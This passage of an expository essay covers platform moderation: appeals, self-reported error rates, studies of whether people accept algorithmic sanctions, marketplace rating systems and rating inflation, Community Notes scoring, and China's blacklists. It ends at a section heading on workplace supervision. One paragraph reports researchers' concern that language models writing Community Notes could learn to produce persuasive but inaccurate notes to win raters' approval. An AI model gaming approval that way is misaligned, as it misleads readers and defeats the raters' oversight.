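Users can put pressure on a platform by leaving, which works best when a rival already exists. Bluesky passed 20 million accounts in November 2024 as people left X after the US election. Leaving Facebook is a weak threat unless many users go together, because most of a user's friends would stay behind.

An appeal can correct one decision, and a company can learn from many successful appeals that its threshold is too low or its instructions are unclear. For this to work, users must be able to explain what the software missed. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta did not let Facebook and Instagram users challenge decisions effectively, partly because they couldn't add explanations or evidence to their appeals (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

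Meta set up and funds the Oversight Board, which has published rulings on selected cases since January 2021. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. In one of the first cases, Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms as nudity, although the rules allowed the post. The board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* argues that people should be told whether a person or a machine removed their post, and should be able to point out on appeal that it was, for example, satire.

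According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company had responded to 326 recommendations from its Oversight Board by the end of 2025 and committed to 80% of them, a share that includes those it agreed only to explore. Users don't elect the board's members. The board did not get to consider Meta's January 2025 changes in advance, and it later criticised the company for announcing them hastily.

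Voters can influence moderation rules through legislators, who gave Europeans the right to a statement of reasons and to an appeal that isn't decided by a machine alone. This is slow, and it serves users only as well as the legislature does. Governments can also use legislation to demand removals that suit officials, and the changes Meta made before Trump took office suggest that a company may adjust its rules to please a government without any new law.

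### Figures that companies report about themselves

Nearly every number about central moderation comes from the companies. Meta publishes its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company's labellers check a sample of removed posts against its policies, so a removal counts as correct if the post broke a rule, even if few users support that rule. A company can also raise its precision by removing fewer posts. In the invented example, precision is 95% at the highest threshold and 44% at the lowest.

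The choice of denominator also affects how small an error rate looks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted that quarter. If people posted 200 billion items, that rate would allow for nearly 200 million wrongful removals. A quarterly average can also hide a brief rise in errors. Late in 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, a kind of error that thousands of separate reviewers would be unlikely to make all at once.

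The EU's data also have gaps. Trujillo and colleagues found problems in the reports of all eight social media platforms they examined, even after the Commission imposed a common format. TikTok submitted no statements on 36 days of the second half of 2025, and X submitted half of its statements more than 30 days after the decision. Google reported 47 million monthly YouTube users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements from the months around the European elections of June 2024 and found no significant change in moderation. They couldn't tell whether the platforms had made no adjustments or the database's structure had hidden them.

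Changes in measurement can look like changes in behaviour. By Meta's published estimates, violent and graphic content roughly tripled as a share of Facebook views between late 2024 and mid-2026, to just over 0.2%. But Meta attributed much of one large increase to a 2025 change in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. It has since started using AI for this measurement too, so similar systems may now both enforce the rules and estimate how many violations are missed. To check such estimates, outsiders would have to label a random sample of posts themselves, including removed ones. The EU's public database doesn't contain the posts, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) concludes that nobody could tell from its entries whether a decision was right.

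## Surveys and experiments on whether people accept algorithmic sanctions as fair

A company can measure how often its removals match its policy without learning whether the people it sanctions think they were treated fairly. People may follow rules even when nobody is checking if they think the enforcer is entitled to decide, but they may complain, evade the rules or leave if they feel wronged. If users readily accept automated sanctions, the operator avoids trouble, but users lose some of the influence their resistance gave them.

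### Why people accept decisions they dislike

According to the psychologist Tom Tyler, people judge how an authority reaches a decision separately from the decision itself. If they think the procedure was fair, they more readily accept a decision that goes against them and more willingly obey the authority afterwards. Psychologists call this kind of fairness procedural justice.

Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, describe four things that people look for in an authority. People want a chance to give their side (voice), rules that are applied consistently and explained (neutrality), and respect. They also want to believe that the authority sincerely cares about their needs (trust in its motives). A driver stopped for speeding may resent the fine less if the police officer listens to her explanation, shows her the radar reading, speaks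 politely and seems to care more about accidents than about raising money.

According to this theory, people value fair treatment because it shows that they belong to a group and have some standing in it. Courtesy from an outsider doesn't show this, and people dealing with outsiders care more about what they get. Katsaros and colleagues were therefore unsure whether the theory would hold on social media, where users may not feel part of any community.

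Courts are the usual example of an authority that can survive unpopular decisions. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) note in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* that after the US Supreme Court in effect settled the disputed 2000 presidential election, people complied quickly and the court's standing did not measurably fall.

### What software can offer

Moderation by software can fall more heavily on some people than on others, even though software seems best placed to be neutral because it scores posts consistently. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), which examines Arabic posts that Facebook censored during the Palestine-Israel conflict, cites research suggesting that political conservatives, transgender users and African Americans have their posts moderated more often than other users.

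Voice is harder to provide. An online form can collect a user's side of the story, and a language model can write a reply that refers to it, but the user may doubt that anyone with the power to change the decision will read what she wrote. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) similarly argues that software could add up each side's speaking time in court, but the total wouldn't establish that the hearing was fair. The paper describes being able to appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard.

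Even a politely worded form letter may not feel respectful. In New Public's *Social media punishment does not need to be a Kafkaesque nightmare*, a writer who mostly watched videos on TikTok describes losing their account under a policy on young people's safety. The writer emailed to ask why and got only standard wording in reply. They felt disrespected and helpless, and thought that explaining their case to a jury of other users might have helped even if the ban had stood. One person's story can't show how common this is, but it shows how software can apply a rule consistently without giving users a voice or making them feel respected.

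Software has no motives for a user to trust, so she has to judge the company's.

### Users who don't know why a post disappeared

Most research on how people react to post removals predates language-model moderators. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand the reason for it and 29% expressed frustration. Reddit didn't automatically notify people of removals, so some found out only when they noticed their post was missing.

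Users who had read the forum's rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to say they would post again. But people who read rules may be more cooperative to begin with. In a companion analysis of a sample of 32 million Reddit posts, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), users who got an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. This is better evidence because it doesn't rely on self-reports, though forums that explain their removals may also have clearer rules.

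In an experiment by Tyler and others, Facebook sent a message about its rules and procedures to a random selection of users whose posts it had removed. These users were less likely to have posts removed later, as cited by Katsaros and colleagues.

Explanations can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) analysed 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users of r/AskReddit and r/science, and compared people who had seen a public explanation of why somebody else's post was removed with similar people who hadn't. Those who had seen one became more active afterwards. Explanations that only the offender sees can't have this effect, but a company could easily have its software post them publicly.

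### Algorithms, contractors, experts and juries

A user who objects when software removes her post may think the post should have stayed up, dislike that a machine made the decision, or mind that she got no proper explanation or appeal. Researchers can't distinguish these objections by asking only whether people like automated moderation.

Pan and colleagues separated the effect of agreeing with a moderation decision from the effect of knowing who made it. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each, attributing one to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of ordinary users. The decisions concerned nine posts that people disagreed about, and the researchers chose at random whether a post stayed up or came down. Participants then answered five questions, such as whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using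 it. Their answers gave a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, and the other differences could have been due to chance. Agreement with the decision had a much larger effect. Participants who most agreed gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who most disagreed.

Agreement appears four times as important as the decision-maker because that comparison uses the two extremes of opinion. One step on the five-point agreement scale corresponded to a difference of about 1.9 points, roughly the same as replacing the algorithm with experts. The researchers also chose posts that divided people, and their participants were onlookers who had lost nothing.

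About half the participants named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, but 34% considered it the least trustworthy and 30% the most trustworthy. A quarter of participants said software couldn't handle the nuance and context of human language. That objection was stronger in 2022 than it is now.

Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, also tested explanations, with 2,870 people from representative samples in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants learned that either a person or an algorithm had deleted a comment containing profanity or hate speech. They got a specific explanation, a link to the community guidelines, or nothing. They considered the algorithm more transparent than the person, especially when they got no explanation, possibly because they assumed it was following a fixed rule. The link to the guidelines, which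 left them to work out which rule the comment had broken, reduced their trust and made the outcome seem less fair.

Whether people see an algorithm as fair also depends on the task. In a 2018 experiment, Min Kyung Lee found that people thought algorithms were as fair as human managers at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating workers, which they believed required human judgement. Removing spam is more like scheduling, while deciding whether a joke demeans somebody is more like evaluating a worker. People still have doubts about using machines for tasks that require judgement. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review of attitudes to language models in court, cites research in which the public trusted judges who used AI less than judges who relied on their own expertise.

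### People who had broken a rule

Katsaros and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who had recently been required to delete a post for abuse, hateful conduct or promoting self-harm. About 186,000 users saw the invitation and 10,487 began the survey. A third said they had thought their post was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone.

Participants rated how fair the process had been overall and how far they agreed with Twitter's decision. They also answered seven questions about details of the process, such as whether Twitter had considered their point of view. Answers to these seven questions predicted overall fairness ratings better than agreement did, with standardised coefficients of 0.52 and 0.35. Of the seven, feeling respected was most closely related to overall fairness, although nobody from Twitter had spoken to these users.

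This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that agreement mattered most, possibly because the two teams asked about different things. Katsaros and colleagues asked whether "the process" was fair, so answers about the process were bound to predict it well. One of their seven details was whether users understood why Twitter wanted the post gone, which is hard to separate from agreeing with the reason. Pan and colleagues included satisfaction with the particular decision in their legitimacy score, which favours agreement, though their results were consistent on the other four questions. People who have been through a procedure may also care more about it than people who have read a sentence describing it.

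### What job seekers want from a machine

Job applicants, like people sanctioned by an algorithm, may face a software decision they can't argue with, although a rejection doesn't punish them for breaking a norm. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the final decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent check for bias.

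The effects below are in percentage points, and show how much each feature raised the chance that participants chose a system.

| Feature of the system | Effect |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI makes suggestions | 28.7 |
| A human decides after AI screens applicants | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Appeal to a human after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
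| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The study mainly tested why people want an appeal. If they want it only to correct mistakes, they should want it more when mistakes are common. For example, if an appeal reverses half of all wrongful rejections, it rescues 5 in every 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 15 when it wrongly rejects 30%. But participants valued an appeal about equally at every error rate, and the margin of error excluded a change of more than three percentage points across the range. This suggests that people value being heard partly for its own sake, as Tyler's theory predicts.

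Wang and colleagues told participants that an appeal was available but not how well it worked, so another possible explanation is that participants assumed an employer with an error-prone system would also handle appeals carelessly. A higher error rate would then make an appeal more necessary but less useful.

### Which influence is strongest

Whether people agree with the outcome probably has the most influence on how they judge a particular sanction. The contrary result from Twitter depends on a question about the process. The quality of the explanation or appeal seems to come next. Knowing that a machine decided has the smallest effect, at least after the sanction has been imposed. Pan and colleagues found no clear difference between how people judged algorithms and contractors, and Suri and colleagues found that people obeyed a rule from ChatGPT about as often as one from a person.

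The job seekers' strong preference for human decisions is an exception, but they were choosing a system before they had an outcome to agree or disagree with. The human option also differed in more than its label, because it gave a person the final say over the application. If the effects in the table are additive, an appeal and an explanation together mattered about as much to the job seekers as a human decision.

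The appeal that Wang and colleagues described went to a human, so their work doesn't show whether people would accept an appeal reviewed by a language model. To test this, researchers would have to vary whether the model could reverse the decision, and compare it with a person who had the same power. If people valued both equally, companies could offer every user a hearing at little expense. Meta's promise to keep humans for the most serious appeals would matter a good deal if people valued only a hearing by a person.

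### Whom to blame

People can hold a human enforcer responsible for an unfair sanction, as when villagers gossip about a churchwarden who reports people out of spite. When a classifier removes someone's account, that person has no such enforcer to blame.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research on whether people want to punish AI itself. People do blame AI systems for harm, though usually less than they would blame a human who did the same. In studies by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, participants wanted to punish AI systems but were mostly unwilling to grant them the assets or independence that punishment would seem to require. They also doubted that punishment would deter the systems. In an older experiment, a computer program divided a fund unfairly, and participants gave up some of their own money so that the program would get less. They later acknowledged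 that money meant nothing to the program.

Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which a court can punish the developer but this may not satisfy a victim who blames the machine. They call for research and present no new data, and the studies they review are about AI that harms people, not AI that enforces rules on them. Applying the idea to wrongful account bans is therefore an inference, but a modest one, because a ban can also harm people by destroying their income.

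The desire to punish a machine could also help the company that runs it. Ungless and colleagues cite the concern that firms use algorithms to distance themselves from decisions they are responsible for. Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot after the chatbot gave wrong information, but a tribunal held the airline as responsible for the chatbot as for the rest of its website. If users get angry at "the algorithm", they put less pressure on the managers who chose its threshold. Some people do recognize the company's role. In Pan and colleagues' study, 16% of participants worried that a platform could program its own biases into the software.

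### Accepting a system that doesn't serve its users

Experiments show that people can easily perceive an authority as legitimate when it doesn't deserve it. In a study by Pan and colleagues, participants saw an expert panel as more legitimate than an algorithm, even though they knew almost nothing about the experts. The study assigned every outcome at random, so the panel's decisions were no better than the algorithm's.

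Wang and colleagues cite similar findings from outside moderation. People think a procedure is fairer if they can speak, even when it is too late to change the decision. They are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed are too small to help much. A company could exploit this by using a language model to respond patiently to every complaint and reject nearly all of them. Users might stop valuing such hearings once they learned that hardly anybody wins, but that could take a long time because each user sees only their own case.

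Companies have a reason to care about how fair they seem. Twitter's *What procedural justice taught us about fairness* presents procedural justice as a way to build compliant and cooperative communities. The Justice Collaboratory, a centre at Yale Law School that Tyler co-founded, has written a guide for technology companies. Fair treatment can benefit both users and the company, but a company that measures only compliance has no reason to actually hear users out if convincingly appearing to do so works as well. In the Facebook experiment, a message reduced violations without any change in how Facebook had decided those users' cases.

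People can also reject a system that serves them well. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and they may do this even if a human would have made more mistakes. So whether people like a system is not good evidence of whose interests it serves. To find that out, researchers have to examine the rules and who can change them.

### What people say and what they do

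Stated opinions are also a poor guide to behaviour. In a 2023 survey, about two-thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. But Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of US organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. People who need a job may have to apply to these employers anyway.

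Perceived fairness only weakly predicts whether someone will break a rule again. Katsaros and colleagues tracked Twitter users and found that 22% reoffended within 90 days. Those who felt fairly treated were slightly less likely to do so, but the statistical model, which also included past violations, explained only 3% of the variation in reoffending.

On Reddit, users' behaviour even seems to contradict the preference for human decisions. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million removal explanations from 2021 to 2025. They used account names to classify the senders as bots, shared moderation-team accounts, or moderators' personal accounts. From each user's later activity, they estimated the probability that the user had withdrawn from posting or kept breaking rules, and counted the absence of both as compliance. On a scale from 0 to 1, withdrawal was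 0.07 lower after a message from a bot than after one from a personal account, and 0.085 lower than after one from a team account. Compliance was 0.045 and 0.078 higher, respectively.

However, bots and people handle different cases. More than half of the bots' messages were about accounts that were too new, unverified or short of reputation points, problems a user can often solve by waiting. Bots kept their advantage within every kind of violation, and it was greatest for harmful or illegal content. But bots may catch the more obvious violations in each category and leave people with the harder disputes.

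Longer explanations were associated with more repeat violations, particularly for harmful content, while step-by-step reasoning was associated with fewer repeat formatting mistakes, which are easy to correct. Moderators may write more to users who are already causing trouble, so the length itself may not have caused the repeat violations.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that users take a bot's message less personally because the bot doesn't seem to judge them. This would explain why fewer of them leave, but it doesn't mean they accept the rule. Zhou and colleagues' measure of compliance also includes users who think a rule is pointless and have learned to avoid the filter. A bot may keep more users partly because its sanctions, unlike a moderator's rebuke, mean little to them.

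## Market data on ratings and reputation scores

On eBay, Airbnb and Uber, customers still judge behavior themselves, whereas a moderation bot applies its operator's rules. A buyer whose parcel arrives late can give the seller a bad rating, which lowers the score that later buyers see. This is peer punishment, so if customers stop caring about a norm, breaking it should gradually stop affecting scores. But the operator chooses the scale, who may rate, how much each rating counts and what happens when a score is low.

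### Gossip and scores

When a rancher in Shasta County heard a complaint about a neighbour, he usually knew who was complaining and could discount it if that person had a grudge. Someone who sees only an average of strangers' ratings can't do this. But people don't always discount gossip when they could. In a 2007 experiment by Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues, gossip about other players swayed participants even when they could see how those players had behaved.

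Word of mouth also loses much information, and different buyers hear different accounts of the same seller, as Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) point out in *The value of reputation on eBay*. A website can give millions of people the same record at almost no expense. This helps newcomers most, since they have nobody to ask.

### What a good name is worth on eBay

Resnick and colleagues tested whether buyers pay more to a seller with a good record. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards on eBay. At the time, a seller's eBay score was the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated the seller negatively, and Swanson's was above 2,000. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities with no history, assigning the lots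 at random.

Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more to the established seller, or about \$1.20 on a \$15 lot. He sold 63% of his lots, while the new identities sold 56%. The premium was barely significant in a one-sided test, so the true figure could be close to zero or about twice as large. A seller with a bad record can register again under another name, but she then goes without whatever premium a good record earns.

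In a second experiment, with 35 pairs, the researchers gave some of the new sellers one or two negative ratings for misdescribing an item. They expected this to deter buyers but found no effect. The listing page showed only the net score, and buyers had to click on it to see the complaints. Resnick and colleagues also cite a study of laptops, coins and soft toys in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. Complaints are unlikely to work as a sanction if the site's operator puts them where few buyers look.

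### Sellers who hit back

Sellers on eBay received negative ratings in about 1% of transactions, but researchers have estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21%. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, attribute part of the gap to buyers' fear of retaliation. eBay published each rating immediately and let both sides rate each other, so a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and answer a negative one with another.

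In 2007 eBay added detailed ratings that only buyers could give, and showed sellers only the averages. When a buyer gave the lowest detailed ratings and a negative public rating, the seller retaliated 46.8% of the time. When a buyer gave the lowest detailed ratings but a positive public rating, the seller retaliated 0.4% of the time. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest detailed ratings hid their complaint this way.

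Before eBay made the change, Bolton and colleagues compared two possible remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students in Cologne. Buyers bid for goods, and sellers then decided what quality to deliver. Under eBay's old rules, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding ratings that only buyers could give increased those gains by 27%. Hiding both sides' ratings until both had finished rating increased them by 16%, which could have been chance. Buyers also rated less often when ratings were hidden, in 68% of trades instead of 80%.

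eBay also let traders cancel a bad rating if both agreed, which sounds like a way to build forgiveness into the software. But Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, found in laboratory markets that such an option made conflicts worse. Traders distorted their ratings strategically, and both trust and trustworthiness fell. A seller who has nothing to complain about can still give a buyer a negative rating and then offer to trade it for the buyer's.

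Airbnb tested hiding reviews from hosts and guests until both had written one or the deadline had passed. In the control group, each could read the other's review before writing their own. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that hiding the reviews increased the rate of reviews with negative text by 12% among guests and 17% among hosts. One-star ratings from guests fell by 31%, so many of those had probably been retaliation. The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%.

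Removing retaliation made the reviews more honest, but it's less clear that it improved the market. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) found no reduction in adverse selection, where bad listings crowd out good ones because customers can't tell them apart.

Many customers also leave the rating to others, which is second-order free riding. In another experiment, Airbnb offered a \$25 coupon to half of the guests who had gone many days without writing a review. The offer increased the review rate by 70%, and the share of five-star reviews was eight percentage points lower. Guests who had not written reviews were, on average, less satisfied than those who had.

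### How four stars became a punishment

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) tracks the scores that employers gave freelancers on a large online labour market. The average rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. Freelancers may have improved, so the researchers compared the scores with what employers wrote. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers estimate that more than half of the rise over six years came from employers lowering their standards. Scores also rose in four other marketplaces.

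A hypothetical example shows how rating inflation changes the effect of an honest rating. Suppose a freelancer has 20 ratings that average 3.75, about what was typical in 2007. A new client thinks her work is good but not outstanding and gives her four stars, which raises her average to 3.76. Now suppose her 20 ratings are 17 fives and three fours, which gives her the 2016 average of 4.85. The same four-star rating lowers her average to 4.81, and she needs six five-star ratings in a row to get back to 4.85.

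The client now does damage with a rating she may mean as praise, though she has become no harsher. If she realises this, she gives five stars instead, which raises the average further. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a Lyft driver who posted a translation of the scale in his car, with four stars translated as "This driver sucks, fire him slowly".

Fear of retaliation can't be the main cause of rising ratings on the labour market, because the platform already revealed both sides' ratings at the same time. For ten months the platform also collected private ratings from employers that nobody else saw. These went down while public ratings of the same jobs went up, and 28.4% of employers who said privately that they would definitely not rehire someone still gave that person at least four stars in public. When the platform then began to publish the private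 ratings in batches, so that a freelancer usually couldn't tell which employer had given which rating, the scores immediately started to rise. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers didn't want to harm a worker's prospects.

This supports the first step of the argument about human enforcement, since people hold back when punishing bothers them. When a rancher overlooks a neighbor's stray, the leniency stays between the two of them. On a rating site, leniency changes what everyone else's ratings mean, so a customer with a small complaint no longer has a small sanction available. An honest rating of four may contribute to someone losing their job if the operator closes accounts that fall below a cutoff.

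### Prejudice in customers' ratings

Customers' ratings can reflect their prejudices as well as their standards. Anikó Hannák and colleagues reported in 2017 that Black workers received worse ratings than others on the freelance sites TaskRabbit and Fiverr, after adjusting for the differences they could measure. They couldn't observe how well anyone had done the work, so the finding is only suggestive evidence of prejudice.

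A 2025 study in *Nature* provides better evidence because the platform it examined changed its rating scale. Tristan Botelho and colleagues studied a home-repair platform where workers' pay depended partly on their ratings. Under a five-star scale, customers gave slightly lower ratings to workers who weren't white, and these workers earned about 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned for similar jobs. The gap disappeared after the platform switched to thumbs up or thumbs down. Apparently, many people who would take off a star because of a mild prejudice won't give a good repair a thumbs down. Customers had no vote on the switch, which also left them with less information about who does excellent work.

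Ratings can reduce discrimination too. Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang sent Airbnb hosts booking requests from invented guests. When guests had no reviews, hosts accepted 47.9% of those with white-sounding names and 28.8% of those with African American-sounding names, according to the researchers' Cato Institute brief. In their published study, one positive review made the two rates statistically indistinguishable. Hosts seem to have used race as a substitute for missing information about guests.

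### Ratings from people who never bought anything

A score reflects what customers care about only if customers wrote the ratings. Filippas and colleagues cite older research showing that restaurants posted fake Yelp reviews to improve their own reputations and to harm competitors. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio (2022) watched Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers bought reviews. After they stopped, both fell, and one-star reviews from disappointed customers became more common.

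Amazon said it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, but nobody outside the company can tell how many it missed. Sellers no longer have to pay a person to write each fake review, because language models have removed most of the effort of writing a convincing one. In 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, classified about 3% of nearly 30,000 reviews of popular Amazon products as AI-written. These were more likely than the rest to give five stars. The share of AI-written reviews doesn't measure the share of fakes, because a real customer may use a chatbot to edit a complaint and a fraudster may write without one.

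Governments have begun to treat fake reviews as fraud. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, since October 2024, with penalties of more than \$50,000 per violation. Britain followed with a ban in April 2025. Platform operators can also limit who may rate. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied accepts ratings only after a paid contract, which makes each fake rating expensive.

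### Community Notes and agreement across camps

In X's Community Notes program, users can write a short note to correct or add context to a misleading post, and other users rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A public note is a mild sanction for misleading people. The program tries to estimate how helpful people find a note after adjusting for their viewpoints, because a simple average of the ratings would let a large political camp attach notes to whatever it disliked.

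The software predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The constant $\mu$ represents how favourably people rate notes in general, $i_u$ how lenient this rater is, and $i_n$ how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies a factor for the rater by a factor for the note. These factors have no preset meaning. The software places raters and notes on a line according to who tends to agree with whom, and in practice the line largely reflects political alignment. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, the product is positive and the software predicts a better rating.

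The software chooses values that bring its predictions close to the actual ratings, but it also penalises large values. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty is five times as heavy on the individual terms $i_u$ and $i_n$ as on the factors. The software therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method, explains that a note gets a high $i_n$ only if raters with diverse factors like it. X shows the note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if $i_n$ is −0.08 or below; notes in between need more ratings.

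For example, suppose 90 raters belong to one camp, with $f_u = 1$, and 10 to the other, with $f_u = -1$. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, $\mu$ is 0.3, and the example omits the penalties and differences in leniency.

| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Large camp finds it helpful | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Small camp finds it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Simple average | 0.9 | 0.8 |
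| Note's factor, $f_n$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's own term, $i_n$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

For the first note, the equation gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 in the large camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 in the small one, which matches the ratings exactly. The note is more popular overall, but viewpoint accounts for much of its popularity.

This protects a minority from notes that only the majority wants, but it also gives either camp something close to a veto, since a true note stays hidden if one side refuses to rate it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X places users along only one dimension to avoid fitting the model to noise. If users also divide by nationality or religion, the software may count agreement within one of those groups as agreement across camps. The estimate of a note's quality also gives every rater equal weight, however careful they are, according to *Quality-Sensitive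 Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026).

Published notes seem to be fairly accurate and to have some effect. A 2024 study in *JAMA* judged 97.5% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that reposts of a post fell by nearly half once it had a note, compared with similar posts without one. The reduction over a post's whole life is much smaller, because many posts have done most of their spreading before the note appears. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.7 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than one in ten.

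In July 2025 X began letting AI programs write Community Notes, and in early 2026 it added notes that software drafts and contributors help revise. People still rate the notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Haiwen Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, had warned that too many drafts could overwhelm the raters and that models might learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. The second risk arises because the scoring formula rewards notes for winning approval from raters in different camps and does not include a measure of accuracy.

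### China's lists and local scores

China's social credit system, which the government set out in a 2014 plan, is mainly a collection of official records and blacklists, many of them about companies. No national system gives every citizen a single score based on their behaviour, although people outside China often believe one does. The best-known blacklist names people who have failed to obey a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt the court believes they can afford. People on it can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy a plane ticket.

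Some Chinese cities have run points schemes closer to the popular picture of social credit. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points, gained some for volunteering and lost some for offences such as traffic violations. Officials and local volunteers collected much of the information by hand. Sesame Credit, which many foreign reports confused with the state system, is an optional commercial score for users of the payment service Alipay. Since late 2020, the central government has told authorities to blacklist people only where laws or regulations allow it.

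The blacklists differ from eBay's ratings because officials, not fellow citizens, decide who is on them. The lists enforce legal duties, though publishing a debtor's name also invites neighbours to disapprove. A debtor who pays is entitled to come off the list. In an online survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka, published in 2019, 80% of 2,209 Chinese respondents approved of social credit systems. Some may have been reluctant to criticise the government, and many knew only the commercial scores, which offer benefits such as renting without a deposit.

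### Whose objectives the formula serves

Customers supply the ratings but have little say in how they are combined. The labour market weights each rating by the value of the contract, so a rating from a client who spent \$1,000 counts a hundred times as much as one from a client who spent \$10. It also displays a score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score, and eBay's detailed ratings expired after twelve months. The operator thus sets one time limit for everyone, whereas people in a village decide for themselves when to forget an offence.

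Most marketplaces take a share of each sale, which gives them a reason both to keep customers from being cheated and to make sellers look trustworthy enough for people to keep buying. Outsiders can seldom tell which motive shaped a rating formula. Bolton and colleagues had figures on how eBay's new ratings changed which sellers made sales, but eBay asked them to keep those confidential. Community Notes is an exception, since X publishes both the code and the ratings. Researchers have rerun the calculation, though they can't change the 0.40 score a note needs to be rated helpful.

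Market data are even weaker evidence of the norms behind the ratings. The buyers who paid Swanson 8.1% more may have disapproved of dishonest sellers, or they may have wanted to be sure their postcards would arrive. A buyer may leave a bad rating to punish a lie or because something went wrong in the post. An average of 4.85 could mean that nearly everyone behaved well, or that customers were too kind or too frightened to complain. To separate satisfaction from kindness, Filippas and colleagues needed employers' written comments and private ratings as well as the public scores. The scores also exclude disappointed customers who said nothing and never came back.

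## Workplace studies of software that takes over supervision

Ratings let customers sanction drivers and sellers, but in factories, shops and warehouses, coworkers and supervisors have usually enforced norms about how hard to work. Employers are now handing part of the supervisors' job to software. Workplaces complicate the argument about human enforcement, because a norm that serves workers may harm their employer.

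### Coworkers who police effort

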